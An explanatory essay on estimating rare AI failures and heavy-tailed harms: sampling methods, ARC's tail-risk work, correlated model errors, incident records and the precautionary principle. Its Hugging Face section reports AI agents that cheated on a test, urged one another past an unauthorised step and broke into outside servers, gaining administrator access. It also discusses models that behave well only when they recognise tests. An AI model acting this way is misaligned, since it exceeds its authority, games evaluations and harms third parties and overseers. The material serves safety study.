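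To estimate how often a model's replies reach a target level of repetitiveness, researchers send it 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 with the most repetitive replies. They then generate variations on those 100 prompts and reject any whose reply is less repetitive than the least repetitive of the 100 replies. They choose the variations in a way that preserves the prompts' original relative frequencies, so each round covers the most repetitive tenth of the one before. They repeat the process until enough replies reach the target. For Qwen3-14B, 41% of replies reached the target after three rounds of selection, so the estimated probability was 0.1³ × 0.41, or about one in 2,400. This took 3,700 prompts, and the same number of random prompts would have produced only one or two such replies.

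Eshra and colleagues generated prompts with a random procedure based on a language model's vocabulary, and their estimates depended heavily on which model's vocabulary they used. For eight of the models they tested, they used the tested model's own vocabulary and then that of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The probability of an overlong reply from Nemotron Nano 9B was 54.5% with the first kind of prompt and 0.93% with the second, a factor of about 59. They describe the changes as up to two orders of magnitude. They conclude that the results are "controlled reference measures" for comparing models and do not estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use.

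The researchers also tested two newer models, using prompts based on the vocabularies of the same two small models. For each behaviour, the same model had the higher probability both times, so comparisons between models may be more reliable than the probabilities themselves, but two models are too few to establish this. In four cases, the researchers checked their estimates against ordinary sampling and the two agreed well, but they do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events.

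A failure that either happens or does not, such as revealing a password, has no intermediate levels to select on. Testers could instead select on its elicitation probability, the chance that a given prompt produces the failure, but measuring this through an ordinary chat interface would take many replies to each prompt.

### Estimating risk from a network's internals

All these methods run a model many times. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes instead to estimate rare failures from a network's internal structure, without having to find an input that causes one. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that behaves catastrophically only if 20 internal features are strongly active at once. If each feature is independently active for one input in 100, the chance of all 20 being active is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

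The 2025 ARC post *Competing with sampling* describes a simpler case with three independent conditions, each true for one input in a million. Random sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one where all three are true. Someone who understood the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately from about three million inputs and multiply them.

The obvious weakness is the assumption that the three conditions are independent. If an unusual input that occurs once in a billion makes all three true, the real probability is a billion times the estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem for backup programs in aircraft. ARC expects a good explanation of a network to include such connections between its parts, but an explanation that missed one could produce an estimate that is far too low.

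One of ARC's proposed methods starts with a description of the possible inputs, such as a bell curve, and estimates layer by layer how the network would transform it, ending with a probability for the output. ARC acknowledges that a description fitted to typical behaviour may leave out the features that matter only in rare cases.

If it worked, this approach could help identify a model that behaves well because it recognises tests. Such a model might fail to recognise one test in a trillion and misbehave. Testers would never find that failure, but an estimate of its probability could distinguish the model from a safe one. The estimate could be rough, because ARC expects a model that sometimes chooses to cause a catastrophe to do so far more often than a safe model would by accident. But the approach would require a program that recognises catastrophic outputs without constantly flagging useful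 ones, and ARC says it does not know how to build one.

Experiments so far have been much smaller. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models would output a particular rare token. Methods based on the models' internal calculations did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

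Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion in the same setting. Importance sampling often found no examples and gave an estimate of zero. An earlier method avoided zeros by splitting the model's internal states into two parts and recombining them as if the parts were independent, but this tended to make the estimates too high. A new method, which works in stages like that of Eshra and colleagues, was generally more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer the earlier method.

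The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (May 2026) reports that ARC could estimate the average output of a basic kind of network without running it, and more efficiently than by sampling. The networks were untrained, with random parameters. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first step of a proof by induction, with trained networks still to come. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director calls the wider programme "an ambitious bet", and it currently offers no way to assess the risk of a leading model.

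### Which assumptions testers can check

These methods weaken the claim that a failure must appear in a test before anyone can estimate its probability. They can also be criticized as ludic, because each relies on a model of the situation that someone specified in advance. This criticism is stronger for some of their assumptions than for others.

| Assumption | How testers can check it | What remains unchecked |
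|---|---|---|
| The harmful behaviour is one the testers have named | Look through records of real use for other harms | Harms that nobody has noticed or that have not happened yet |
| The grader recognises the behaviour | Have people re-grade some responses marked safe | Harm that the people would miss too |
| The test queries resemble those in use | Compare them with past queries or a small trial release | New uses, and attackers who adapt to the model |
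| The tail stays regular | Forecast a large sample from a small part of it | The tail beyond the largest sample |
| Internal features are independent, where a method relies on this | Count how often they occur together | Joint occurrences too rare to count |

The regularity of the tail is the easiest of these to test, and Jones and colleagues tested it over a range of up to about 1,000-fold. It still needs testing for each new model and behaviour, since Zhou found that a small change in threshold can alter estimates of a tail's shape.

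Establishing whether the queries are representative is harder. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often resemble future ones, but they did not study what happens when the two differ. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a very small difference between two distributions of queries can produce an arbitrarily large error in the forecast if the deployment is large enough. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers update the forecast as real queries arrive. This would help with gradual changes in use, but probably not with an attacker who finds a new method and uses it right away.

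No statistical check can show that a list of behaviours to forecast is complete, just as the casino in Taleb's example could not have predicted the tiger attack from its betting records. For example, a forecast of how often a model will give away dangerous information doesn't cover the chance that it will break into another company's computers during a test.

An alarming forecast therefore needs less support than a reassuring one. If the estimated risk from one named behaviour is already too high, a developer has good reason to delay a release, because unlisted behaviours can only add to the total. If the estimate is very low, the developer also has to consider the chance that an assumption is wrong. By Ord and colleagues' argument, that chance may account for most of the remaining risk.

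Most of the forecasts also predict how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm it does. The overlong replies are a partial exception, because the cost of a reply rises with its length. Testers could estimate how often replies pass 20,000 tokens, 50,000 and so on, and calculate the expected cost. They cannot do this for dangerous information, because the harm depends on who receives it and what they do next, which testers cannot learn from the model's response.

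## Whether harms from AI are heavy-tailed

The third premise of the case against benchmarks is that rare, severe events may account for most of the total harm from AI systems. An insurer could check a similar claim about house fires against its records. Nobody has comparable records for AI, so people argue mainly about mechanisms that could turn ordinary failures into enormous losses. Some make a single failure worse, and others cause many failures at once.

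### A million faults or one shared fault

Suppose a million people use an AI system, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of suffering a fault on any given day. If the faults are independent, the number of failures per day follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1:

P(k failures) = e⁻¹/k!

Suppose a million people use an AI system, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a failure each day, so the average is one failure a day. About 37% of days pass without a failure, and the chance of ten or more on one day is about one in nine million. Now suppose instead that all the users share one fault, which has the same one-in-a-million chance of occurring each day but affects everyone when it does. The average is still one failure a day, but the failures come a million at a time, about once every 2,700 years.

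A test that measures the average failure rate per user cannot distinguish the two systems, because the rate is one in a million for both. The combined record of all users could distinguish them. With independent faults, the chance of a week without failures is only about one in 1,100, while with a shared fault almost every week has none. But a developer who sees no failures will probably conclude that the system is safer than expected.

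Even a slight correlation between users' failures makes the daily total much more variable. If the correlation between any two users' failures is ρ, the standard deviation of the total is about √(1 + 999,999ρ). This is 1 when failures are independent, 100 when ρ is 0.01, and 1,000 when all users fail together (ρ = 1).

A shared fault of this kind isn't heavy-tailed in the strict sense, because it can't cause more than a million failures. Heavy tails could arise if some faults are shared much more widely than others. If every model, plug-in and software update is equally likely to fail, and each failure affects all its users, the sizes of the failures will follow the numbers of users, which are very unequal. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance firm, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) say that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers.

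A million simultaneous failures may also do more than a million times the harm of one. A hospital can send patients elsewhere when its computers fail, unless the other hospitals use the same system. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers withdrew their cover. This is a hypothetical scenario, but insurers did withdraw terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. According to Trout and colleagues, this froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

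### Models that make the same mistakes

Companies that use different models can still be exposed to the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models also tended to share mistakes with accurate models from other companies.

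The researchers then simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Firms that all judged perfectly would also have rejected the same people, so the 20% partly reflects real differences between applicants.

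Copies of one model are even more alike. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), their errors had a correlation of about 0.68. By the formula for effective sample size, ten copies were therefore equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that how much of this agreement is excessive depends on what "independent" models would look like and on which models and questions researchers include. Even independent models may share errors, just as two students who have never met will often choose the same tempting wrong answer. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will also appear to share an error.

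For estimating total losses, whether failures coincide matters more than why they do. The errors in these studies were mostly wrong quiz answers, and models that get the same question wrong won't necessarily fail on the same day. The studies make it less plausible that a second supplier's model would fail independently, but they don't show how often severe failures would coincide.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that if everyone adopts the same algorithm, the overall quality of decisions can fall even if that algorithm is more accurate for each user considered alone. This can happen without any unexpected shock, so the result concerns ordinary performance rather than extremes.

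Shared errors also affect tests that are graded by AI. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A safety test with an AI grader may therefore miss the most widely shared faults.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that required them to use a particular software weakness to obtain a hidden answer. Two accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

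OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. According to METR, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

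The timing of the agents' participation is evidence that they influenced one another. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and the share of agents on the board taking part soon rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents' recorded reasoning also shows them responding to one another's requests. In one case that OpenAI describes, an agent paused because an action seemed unauthorised, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The proportion that joined, 700 out of 1,200, isn't evidence of influence on its own, because about 700 would also have joined if each had decided independently with a 58% chance of joining.

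The agents had read a paper about the test, and they also shared the mistaken belief that an automatic scorer would check how they had found the hidden answer. Most already had the answer by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the hundreds of agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers couldn't have raised their scores by doing so.

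Testing one agent at a time could not have measured this behaviour, because a lone agent has no message board to join. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably could not have. The incident is therefore strong evidence against treating agents as independent just because their developer started them separately.

The case is much weaker evidence about how often such things happen. METR examined only agents that had used the board, and the 700 agents are at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so the effect of their similarity cannot be separated from the effect of exchanging messages. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts and expects some of their errors remain.

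The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) maintains in its technical report that the protections on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. METR thinks that filters switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but it did not investigate this.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Some of them later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, though OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected. Estimating a tail exponent requires data on the size of many such incidents, and this is only one.

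### Damage that grows by multiplication

A simple model shows how influence between agents could produce heavy tails. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then leads to an expected total of:

1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

The total averages 2 when R is 0.5, 10 when R is 0.9 and 100 when R is 0.99. If R is exactly 1 and the number of agents is unlimited, the total follows a power law with α = 0.5, so its average is infinite. If R is slightly below 1, the total follows nearly the same power law up to some large size, beyond which larger totals become rare much faster. Testing agents in isolation measures how often the first failure occurs but gives no information about R.

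The message board does not provide a clean estimate of R either. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted, but only 76 had after six hours. Later increases came partly from new batches of agents that OpenAI launched.

Damage can also grow over time until someone stops it. Suppose it starts at 1 and grows at a constant rate g, so that it reaches e^(gt) after time t, while the chance that nobody has stopped it by then is e^(−st). The damage exceeds x if the incident lasts longer than (ln x)/g, which gives:

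P(damage > x) = x^(−s/g)

This is a power law with α = s/g, the rate of stopping divided by the rate of growth. If damage doubles every day and people stop half of the remaining incidents each day, α is 1 and the average damage is infinite. If they stop three quarters, α is 2, and if they stop a quarter, α is about 0.4. The durations are thin-tailed, so the heavy tail comes entirely from the growth.

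The model assumes that damage can keep growing at the same rate forever, but real growth slows once a computer worm runs out of machines to infect or a fraudster runs out of accounts. Within those limits, the model shows why the speed of detection matters so much. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, two days after they broke in. OpenAI's own monitoring raised the alarm six days later, on 19 July.

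If the damage is the product of many independent factors, such as the number of companies attacked and the amount stolen from each, it tends towards a less extreme distribution, the lognormal. The lognormal is still heavy-tailed, but its average is finite.

Attackers look for the worst case, whereas a benchmark usually averages over a fixed set of cases. Suppose an attacker can try 1,000 methods and use only the most damaging one. If severity follows an exponential distribution, the chosen method will typically do about seven times the average damage. With the Pareto distribution used earlier, where α is 1.1, it will typically do at least 50 times the average. Searching therefore makes an existing heavy tail more dangerous but doesn't create one. An attacker can, however, cause very large losses by reusing one method against everyone who relies on the same model.

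### Abrupt threshold crossings

Some systems change suddenly when a gradual pressure passes a critical point, as when a beam bends a little under each added weight and then snaps. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, asks whether a jump of this kind in an AI system could produce heavy-tailed losses. The model depends on four assumptions:

1. A single number, x, describes the state of the system, for example how far its behaviour departs from what its developers intended.
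2. A control parameter, c, varies at random and has some chance of landing just above a threshold, c₀. It might be the computing power used in training or the intensity of attacks.
3. Below the threshold, x stays near zero and there is no loss. Above it, x jumps and the loss increases with x.
4. The jump has no upper limit, and becomes infinitely large as c approaches c₀ from above.

These assumptions do produce a power law if, for example, x = (c − c₀)^(−m) near the threshold and the loss is x^p. The loss then exceeds y only if c is above the threshold by less than y^(−1/(mp)). When y is large, this band is narrow and the chance that c falls in it is roughly proportional to its width, so α = 1/(mp). With m = ½, α is 2 if the loss equals x and 1 if the loss equals x².

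Perrier's derivation has the inequality reversed. It places large losses more than a certain margin above the threshold, and that margin shrinks to zero as the losses grow. The probability of exceeding any loss, however large, would then never fall below some fixed positive number, whereas under a power law it falls toward zero.

The main example also violates the fourth assumption. It is a "fold", a standard type of sudden change, in which x grows like √(c − c₀). Since x is zero at the threshold c₀, the largest losses occur when c goes far beyond it, and losses have a heavy tail only if c does. For example, if c exceeds the threshold by an exponentially distributed amount with mean 1, and the loss equals x, the chance of a loss above y is proportional to e^(−y²), which is a thin tail.

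A threshold therefore explains how a small change could have a large effect, but whether the losses are heavy-tailed depends on what we assume happens once the threshold is crossed. Perrier calls this a toy model and does not fit it to data. Perrier's practical advice, to find such parameters and keep them well away from their thresholds, would be sensible even if the largest possible loss were finite. But nobody has identified such a parameter for catastrophic harm from AI.

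### The case for bounded harm

Most AI failures are small. A chatbot gives someone the wrong opening hours, or a coding agent breaks a program and its owner restores yesterday's version. Those who expect AI harms to stay bounded argue that people will contain more serious failures in the same ordinary way, by noticing the problem and limiting the damage.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that organisations give a system important work only after it has done less important work reliably. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

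They also argue that the main defences against misuse lie outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether the sender is a marketer or a criminal, but the email still has to get past spam filters, browser warnings and a trained employee. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon still needs materials and equipment. Defenders can also use AI. Google, for instance, has added language models to its tools for finding faults in open-source software before attackers do.

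Incentives may also limit accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four driverless-car companies and point out that Waymo, which had the best safety record, outlasted Cruise and Uber's unit. They also expect governments to regulate accidents, because the harm from a country's lax rules falls mainly on that country. They use nuclear power as their model, since its accidents caused a backlash that held the industry back in many countries, and there was no race to build unsafe reactors.

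A developer can correct a shared model once for all its users, whereas a thousand doctors who have learned the same bad habit must each be retrained. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped using the research model responsible. Access limits can also cap losses, however heavy the tail would be without them.

These are good reasons to expect that most failures will stay small, especially accidents in regulated industries. In the growth model, they mean that people stop incidents quickly and that the ceiling on damage is low. Both can hold for a hospital's dose calculator without holding for an agent with access to thousands of companies' computers.

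Gradual adoption is a weaker safeguard against rare faults than against common ones. A robot that steals whenever it is in a hurry will fail an early trial, but a fault that occurs once in a million uses will probably go undetected in many trials. The defences outside the model may not fail independently, particularly if the email filter and the criminal's email come from the same model.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn that when many applications rely on one model, attackers can exploit its weaknesses in all of them, as computer worms exploited Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They propose more competition among developers and wider access to models. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that having more models would help less than their number implies. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also leaves out military AI, where opponents have reasons to make the damage worse.

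Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim to have measured the tail either. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may or may not be zero and that further research could help settle which. They recommend resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it, partly because it does not depend on whether the risk is zero.

### What incident records measure

Several organisations now collect reports of harm from AI. According to *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), the MIT AI Incident Tracker contains about 1,500 incidents. The largest group, 567 incidents, involves malicious actors, and 314 involve failures and limitations of the AI systems. The tracker rates the severity of each incident for ten kinds of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and damage to democracy.

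The ratings are ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 3 by an unspecified amount. As with the grades in *ERRORQUAKE*, no one can estimate a tail exponent from them without first deciding how to convert them into losses.

In one collection of AI incidents, the number of news reports per incident appears to follow a power law. *RiskNet* (2026) groups about 265,000 reports into 54,386 incidents. The average incident has about five reports, while a few have vastly more, and the fitted exponent is 2.53. If this describes the density of the distribution, as is usual in such fits, the tail exponent α is about 1.5. The fit describes how much attention incidents receive, which can differ from how much harm they cause. For example, a chatbot that insults a celebrity may get more coverage than a fraud that empties a thousand bank accounts.

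News coverage also affects which incidents enter the records. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares the two best-known public databases, which define an incident slightly differently, and warns that people systematically underreport harms from AI. Underreporting can distort the estimated tail exponent, α, as well as the total harm. If the chance that an incident gets reported rises with the square root of its size, a true α of 1.5 will appear as 1 in the data, because smaller incidents are more likely to be missing.

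Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is getting heavier. They report that newer models have higher average scores on published benchmarks of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, while the worst incidents have become more serious. In 2022 the notable cases involved chatbots that invented refund policies, and by 2025 families were suing over deaths.

However, the largest loss on record will tend to rise as people use AI more, even if the distribution of losses stays the same. Trout and colleagues say that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If the number of incidents also quadrupled and α stayed at 1.5, the largest loss would typically be about 2.5 times as big. A few lawsuits are not enough to show whether the largest loss has grown faster than that.

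### Choosing a comparison

AI has no loss record, so analysts have to use records from other fields. Chen and Wang's estimates for cyber losses and Cirillo and Taleb's for wars and pandemics imply very heavy tails. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no useful reference class exists for AI risk. That is a fair objection to using a tail exponent from another field, but it also applies to assuming that AI harms have thin tails by analogy with household appliances.

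It makes more sense to choose a comparison by how the harm would happen than by whether AI is involved.

| Comparison | What it has in common with harm from AI | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by doctors or lawyers | A wrong answer usually harms one client | Professionals are not copies of one another |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers can reuse one method against many users of the same software | Past attacks depended on the number and skill of human attackers |
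| Pandemics | Each case can cause more cases | Most AI failures do not spread, and developers can repair a model centrally |
| Wars | Opponents respond by escalating | Few uses of AI involve armed opponents |

The first comparison is reasonable for a chatbot whose answers a professional checks, and it gives little reason to expect a heavy tail. Cyberattacks are the closest match for agents that can act on other computers, as the Hugging Face incident illustrates. Pandemics and wars are relevant mainly if AI helps to cause one. Their death tolls would then be direct evidence of how severe the harm could be, but not of how likely AI is to contribute.

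Even the cyber comparison has been of limited use so far. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) compared a proposed list of categories of loss from AI agents with a public database of cyber incidents. All but one of 10,037 incidents fitted at least one category. The paper treats this as evidence that the categories are realistic, and explicitly not as an estimate of how often AI agents will cause such losses. The comparison is also not a very demanding test of the categories, since they fit nearly every incident.

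Estimating α directly would take a lot of data. The standard method has a typical error of about α/√k, where k is the number of large losses in the tail. If α is 1.1, reducing the error to 0.05 takes about 480 large losses. If the tail is the largest 5% of losses, that requires nearly 10,000 incidents with losses of known size, and more if many of them share a cause.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared incident database and governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, but they doubt such records will stay useful for long. By their account, the length of task that agents can complete alone doubles about every four months, so a tail exponent estimated from several years of losses would mostly describe systems that people no longer use.

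## Ruin, precaution and decisions without a reliable average

Developers have to decide whether to release AI systems even when nobody can estimate the average harm. They can start by asking which losses would be permanent. Such a loss is called ruin, and later gains cannot offset it. A gambler who has lost all his money cannot bet to win it back, and an extinct species cannot return.

### Repeated exposure

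If every release carries the same probability p of ruin and the risks are independent, the chance of ruin over n releases is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 0.1% chance of ruin per release becomes 9.5% over 100 releases and 63% over 1,000. An average over many cases can obscure this cumulative risk. If 1,000 companies each take a 0.1% risk of bankruptcy, about one will fail and the rest will stay in business, but a society that takes a 0.1% risk of destruction 1,000 times will probably not survive.

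A bet that pays well on average can still be ruinous. Suppose a gambler stakes all his money on every round, with a 60% chance of doubling it and a 40% chance of losing it. After ten rounds, his average wealth is about 6.2 times what he started with. But he has a 99.4% chance of having nothing, and the whole average comes from the remaining 0.6%, in which he has 1,024 times his starting money.

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) point out that people tend to judge each small risk of ruin as a one-off. If one such risk seems reasonable, so will the next, and someone who keeps accepting them will eventually be ruined with probability 1. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

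That conclusion requires the risk not to fall too quickly. If the first release has a 0.1% risk and each later one is 10% less risky than the last, the total never exceeds 1%, however many releases there are. The conclusion also depends on the risks being independent. If there is a 0.1% chance that every system of a certain design is fatal and a 99.9% chance that none is, the risk over 1,000 releases is still 0.1%. Developers learn from each release, which should make the next one safer, but the next system is usually also more capable, which may make it riskier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

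### The precautionary principle

Taleb and colleagues propose that if an action might cause severe harm to health or the environment worldwide, nobody should take it without near-certainty that it is safe. They place the burden of proof on the people proposing the action. They limit this rule to harm that is both systemic, meaning it can spread through a whole society or ecosystem, and irreversible. For local or recoverable harm, they recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

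They put the burden of proof on the proposer because people normally learn about a danger from its early victims, but evidence of ruin comes too late to act on. They also think analysts can often establish whether harm could spread everywhere without calculating its probability.

Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops but not to small amounts of nuclear power. A nuclear accident can be terrible, but scientists have studied the risks extensively, and the damage from one plant stays far below a global scale. Modified crops can breed with wild plants, and farmers grow a few varieties over huge areas. In 2014, almost 90% of American corn and 94% of American soybeans were genetically modified. An undiscovered fault could therefore affect food supplies and ecosystems together, and nobody could collect all the altered plants. Because the distinction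 depends on scale, Taleb and colleagues would apply the principle to nuclear power too if countries used enough of it.

The argument about crops gives good reasons to think that a harmful gene could spread widely, but much weaker reasons to think that the result would be ruin. Invasive weeds also spread widely, and most do not cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues answer a similar objection, that Europeans imported potatoes without disaster, by saying that surviving one risk doesn't show that the next is safe. That is correct, but it gives no reason to think that the next risk is dangerous.

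### Whether advanced AI qualifies

Failures of AI systems can be systemic, since many companies rely on the same few models and agents can influence one another. But wide use alone does not make a risk systemic. Vaccines reach billions of people, yet Taleb and colleagues exempt vaccination from their precautionary principle because they see no systemic risk in it. A model that a company runs on its own servers is like a vaccine in one respect, because the supplier can stop providing it. An open-weight model is more like a genetically modified seed, since nobody can recall every copy after people have downloaded it. An agent that could copy itself onto other computers would be even more like such a seed.

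Most AI failures don't meet the condition of irreversibility. People can restore deleted files and refund mistaken payments. A wrong dose can kill a patient, but society survives and can learn from the death. The clearest candidates for ruin are a pandemic that AI helped someone create and a permanent loss of human control over AI. Neither has happened, but Taleb and colleagues would not find that reassuring, because only a society that had avoided ruin could make that observation. However, that argument applies to every imaginable catastrophe, so a critic still has to describe a credible way for a particular one to happen.

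No developer can offer near-certainty about safety. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The principle therefore suits only some AI systems. There is a reasonable case for applying it to agents that could spread beyond anyone's control, or to models that could help a novice start a pandemic. A hospital's dose calculator belongs under ordinary risk management, even though its mistakes can kill patients.

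Ethics Unwrapped, an educational website at the University of Texas, is more doubtful. Its answer to whether the precautionary principle gives useful guidance on AI is "Probably not", because most versions apply only once the scientific evidence of danger reaches some threshold, and experts disagree too strongly to say whether it has. Taleb and colleagues would answer that greater uncertainty calls for more caution, since it makes extreme outcomes more likely. That argument works when people agree on how a harm would come about but are unsure how large it would be, and is less convincing when they disagree about whether the harm is possible at all.

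Taleb's reported remarks on AI in February 2026 were about the stock market. According to Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he told Bloomberg that the rise in AI shares depended too heavily on a few companies, that investors were underpricing tail risk, and that some software companies would probably go bankrupt. He also told investors always to hedge. He advises Universa Investments, which sells protection against market crashes, so he has a commercial interest in that recommendation. In the reported remarks, he did not say whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so they are not evidence of his view on that question.

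### When caution is also risky

Taleb and colleagues argue that the principle does not forbid everyday risks such as crossing a road, because people look first and one pedestrian's death does not spread to everybody else. This answers the common objection that nothing is completely safe, so the principle would keep everyone at home. They want societies to keep experimenting, provided each mistake stays small enough to learn from.

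The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more serious objection, which Ethics Unwrapped summarises. He calls the precautionary principle "incoherent" because restrictions can cause harm too. AI has already helped develop vaccines and predict the shapes of proteins, and slowing it down would delay further benefits. If acting and not acting might both cause serious harm, a rule against risking serious harm forbids both.

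Taleb and colleagues can answer part of this, because their rule covers only ruin. If a one-year delay held back a treatment that would save 500,000 people annually, the loss of life would be enormous, but humanity would recover. Unlike extinction, the delay can also end at any time.

Their answer fails if waiting also carries a risk of ruin. Suppose other dangers, such as natural pandemics, pose a 0.3% risk of ruin, and a new AI system would remove a third of that risk but add a 0.1% risk of its own. The total is then about 0.3% with or without the system. A small change in any of these numbers would change the decision, and nobody can estimate them that precisely. A less careful developer elsewhere may also go ahead while a country waits.

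Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because it lasts forever. Any chance of ruin, however small, then outweighs any finite benefit. But this doesn't help a decision-maker choose between two options that both carry some risk of ruin, since both have infinite expected harm. The decision-maker would still have to compare the probabilities of ruin.

A finite version of the idea avoids this difficulty. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. Someone who counts every life equally and is willing to ignore a one-in-1,000 chance of a single death should ignore a threat to all eight billion people only if its probability is below one in eight trillion. By the rule of three, testers would need about 24 trillion clean trials to demonstrate that.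 Price's rule is a good reason to keep investigating a danger, but it does not determine how much benefit to give up to avoid it.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman formalized the problem of infinite harm in 2009, in his work on climate change. His "dismal theorem" concerns how much people should pay now for a guaranteed benefit in a future that might be catastrophically poor.

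An extra dollar is worth more to someone who has little. In one common model, its value is 1/c², where c is a person's consumption compared with today's, so halving consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster that leaves c anywhere between a floor f and 1, with every level equally likely, and that otherwise c stays at 1. Without any discount for the delay, the average value of a guaranteed future dollar, in today's dollars, is:

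0.99 + 0.01/f

If people are sure to keep at least 1% of their present consumption, the dollar is worth about $2 today. If the floor is a millionth of present consumption, it is worth about $10,000. With no floor, its value is infinite, and cost-benefit analysis would justify paying almost anything for it. The value rises this much even though the chance of disaster is only 1%, because the worst outcomes count for so much.

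William Nordhaus, another climate economist, agreed with Weitzman that the choice of distribution is important, but replied that the theorem's conditions are too restrictive to apply to many real decisions. The infinite result requires consumption near zero to be infinitely bad. People do not seem to value their own lives that way, since they will drive across town to save a few dollars despite a small risk of a fatal crash.

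A floor on consumption, or a limit on how bad extinction can be, makes the answer finite. But as the example shows, the answer can still change several thousandfold with the choice of floor, much as the average of a heavy-tailed loss depends on the maximum loss assumed. Nordhaus's criticism is therefore a good reason to reject unlimited spending on every imaginable catastrophe, but it doesn't provide a reliable figure for the expected loss from an AI disaster.

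### Probabilities of extinction

People who distrust benchmark scores sometimes rely on the probability that AI will cause human extinction. The same objection applies if they treat that probability like the known odds of a game. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on such figures.

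They consider three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases, but there are none of AI causing extinction or anything close to it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development. The remaining way is personal judgment. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records. A quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the forecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion, even though they were paid for persuading others.

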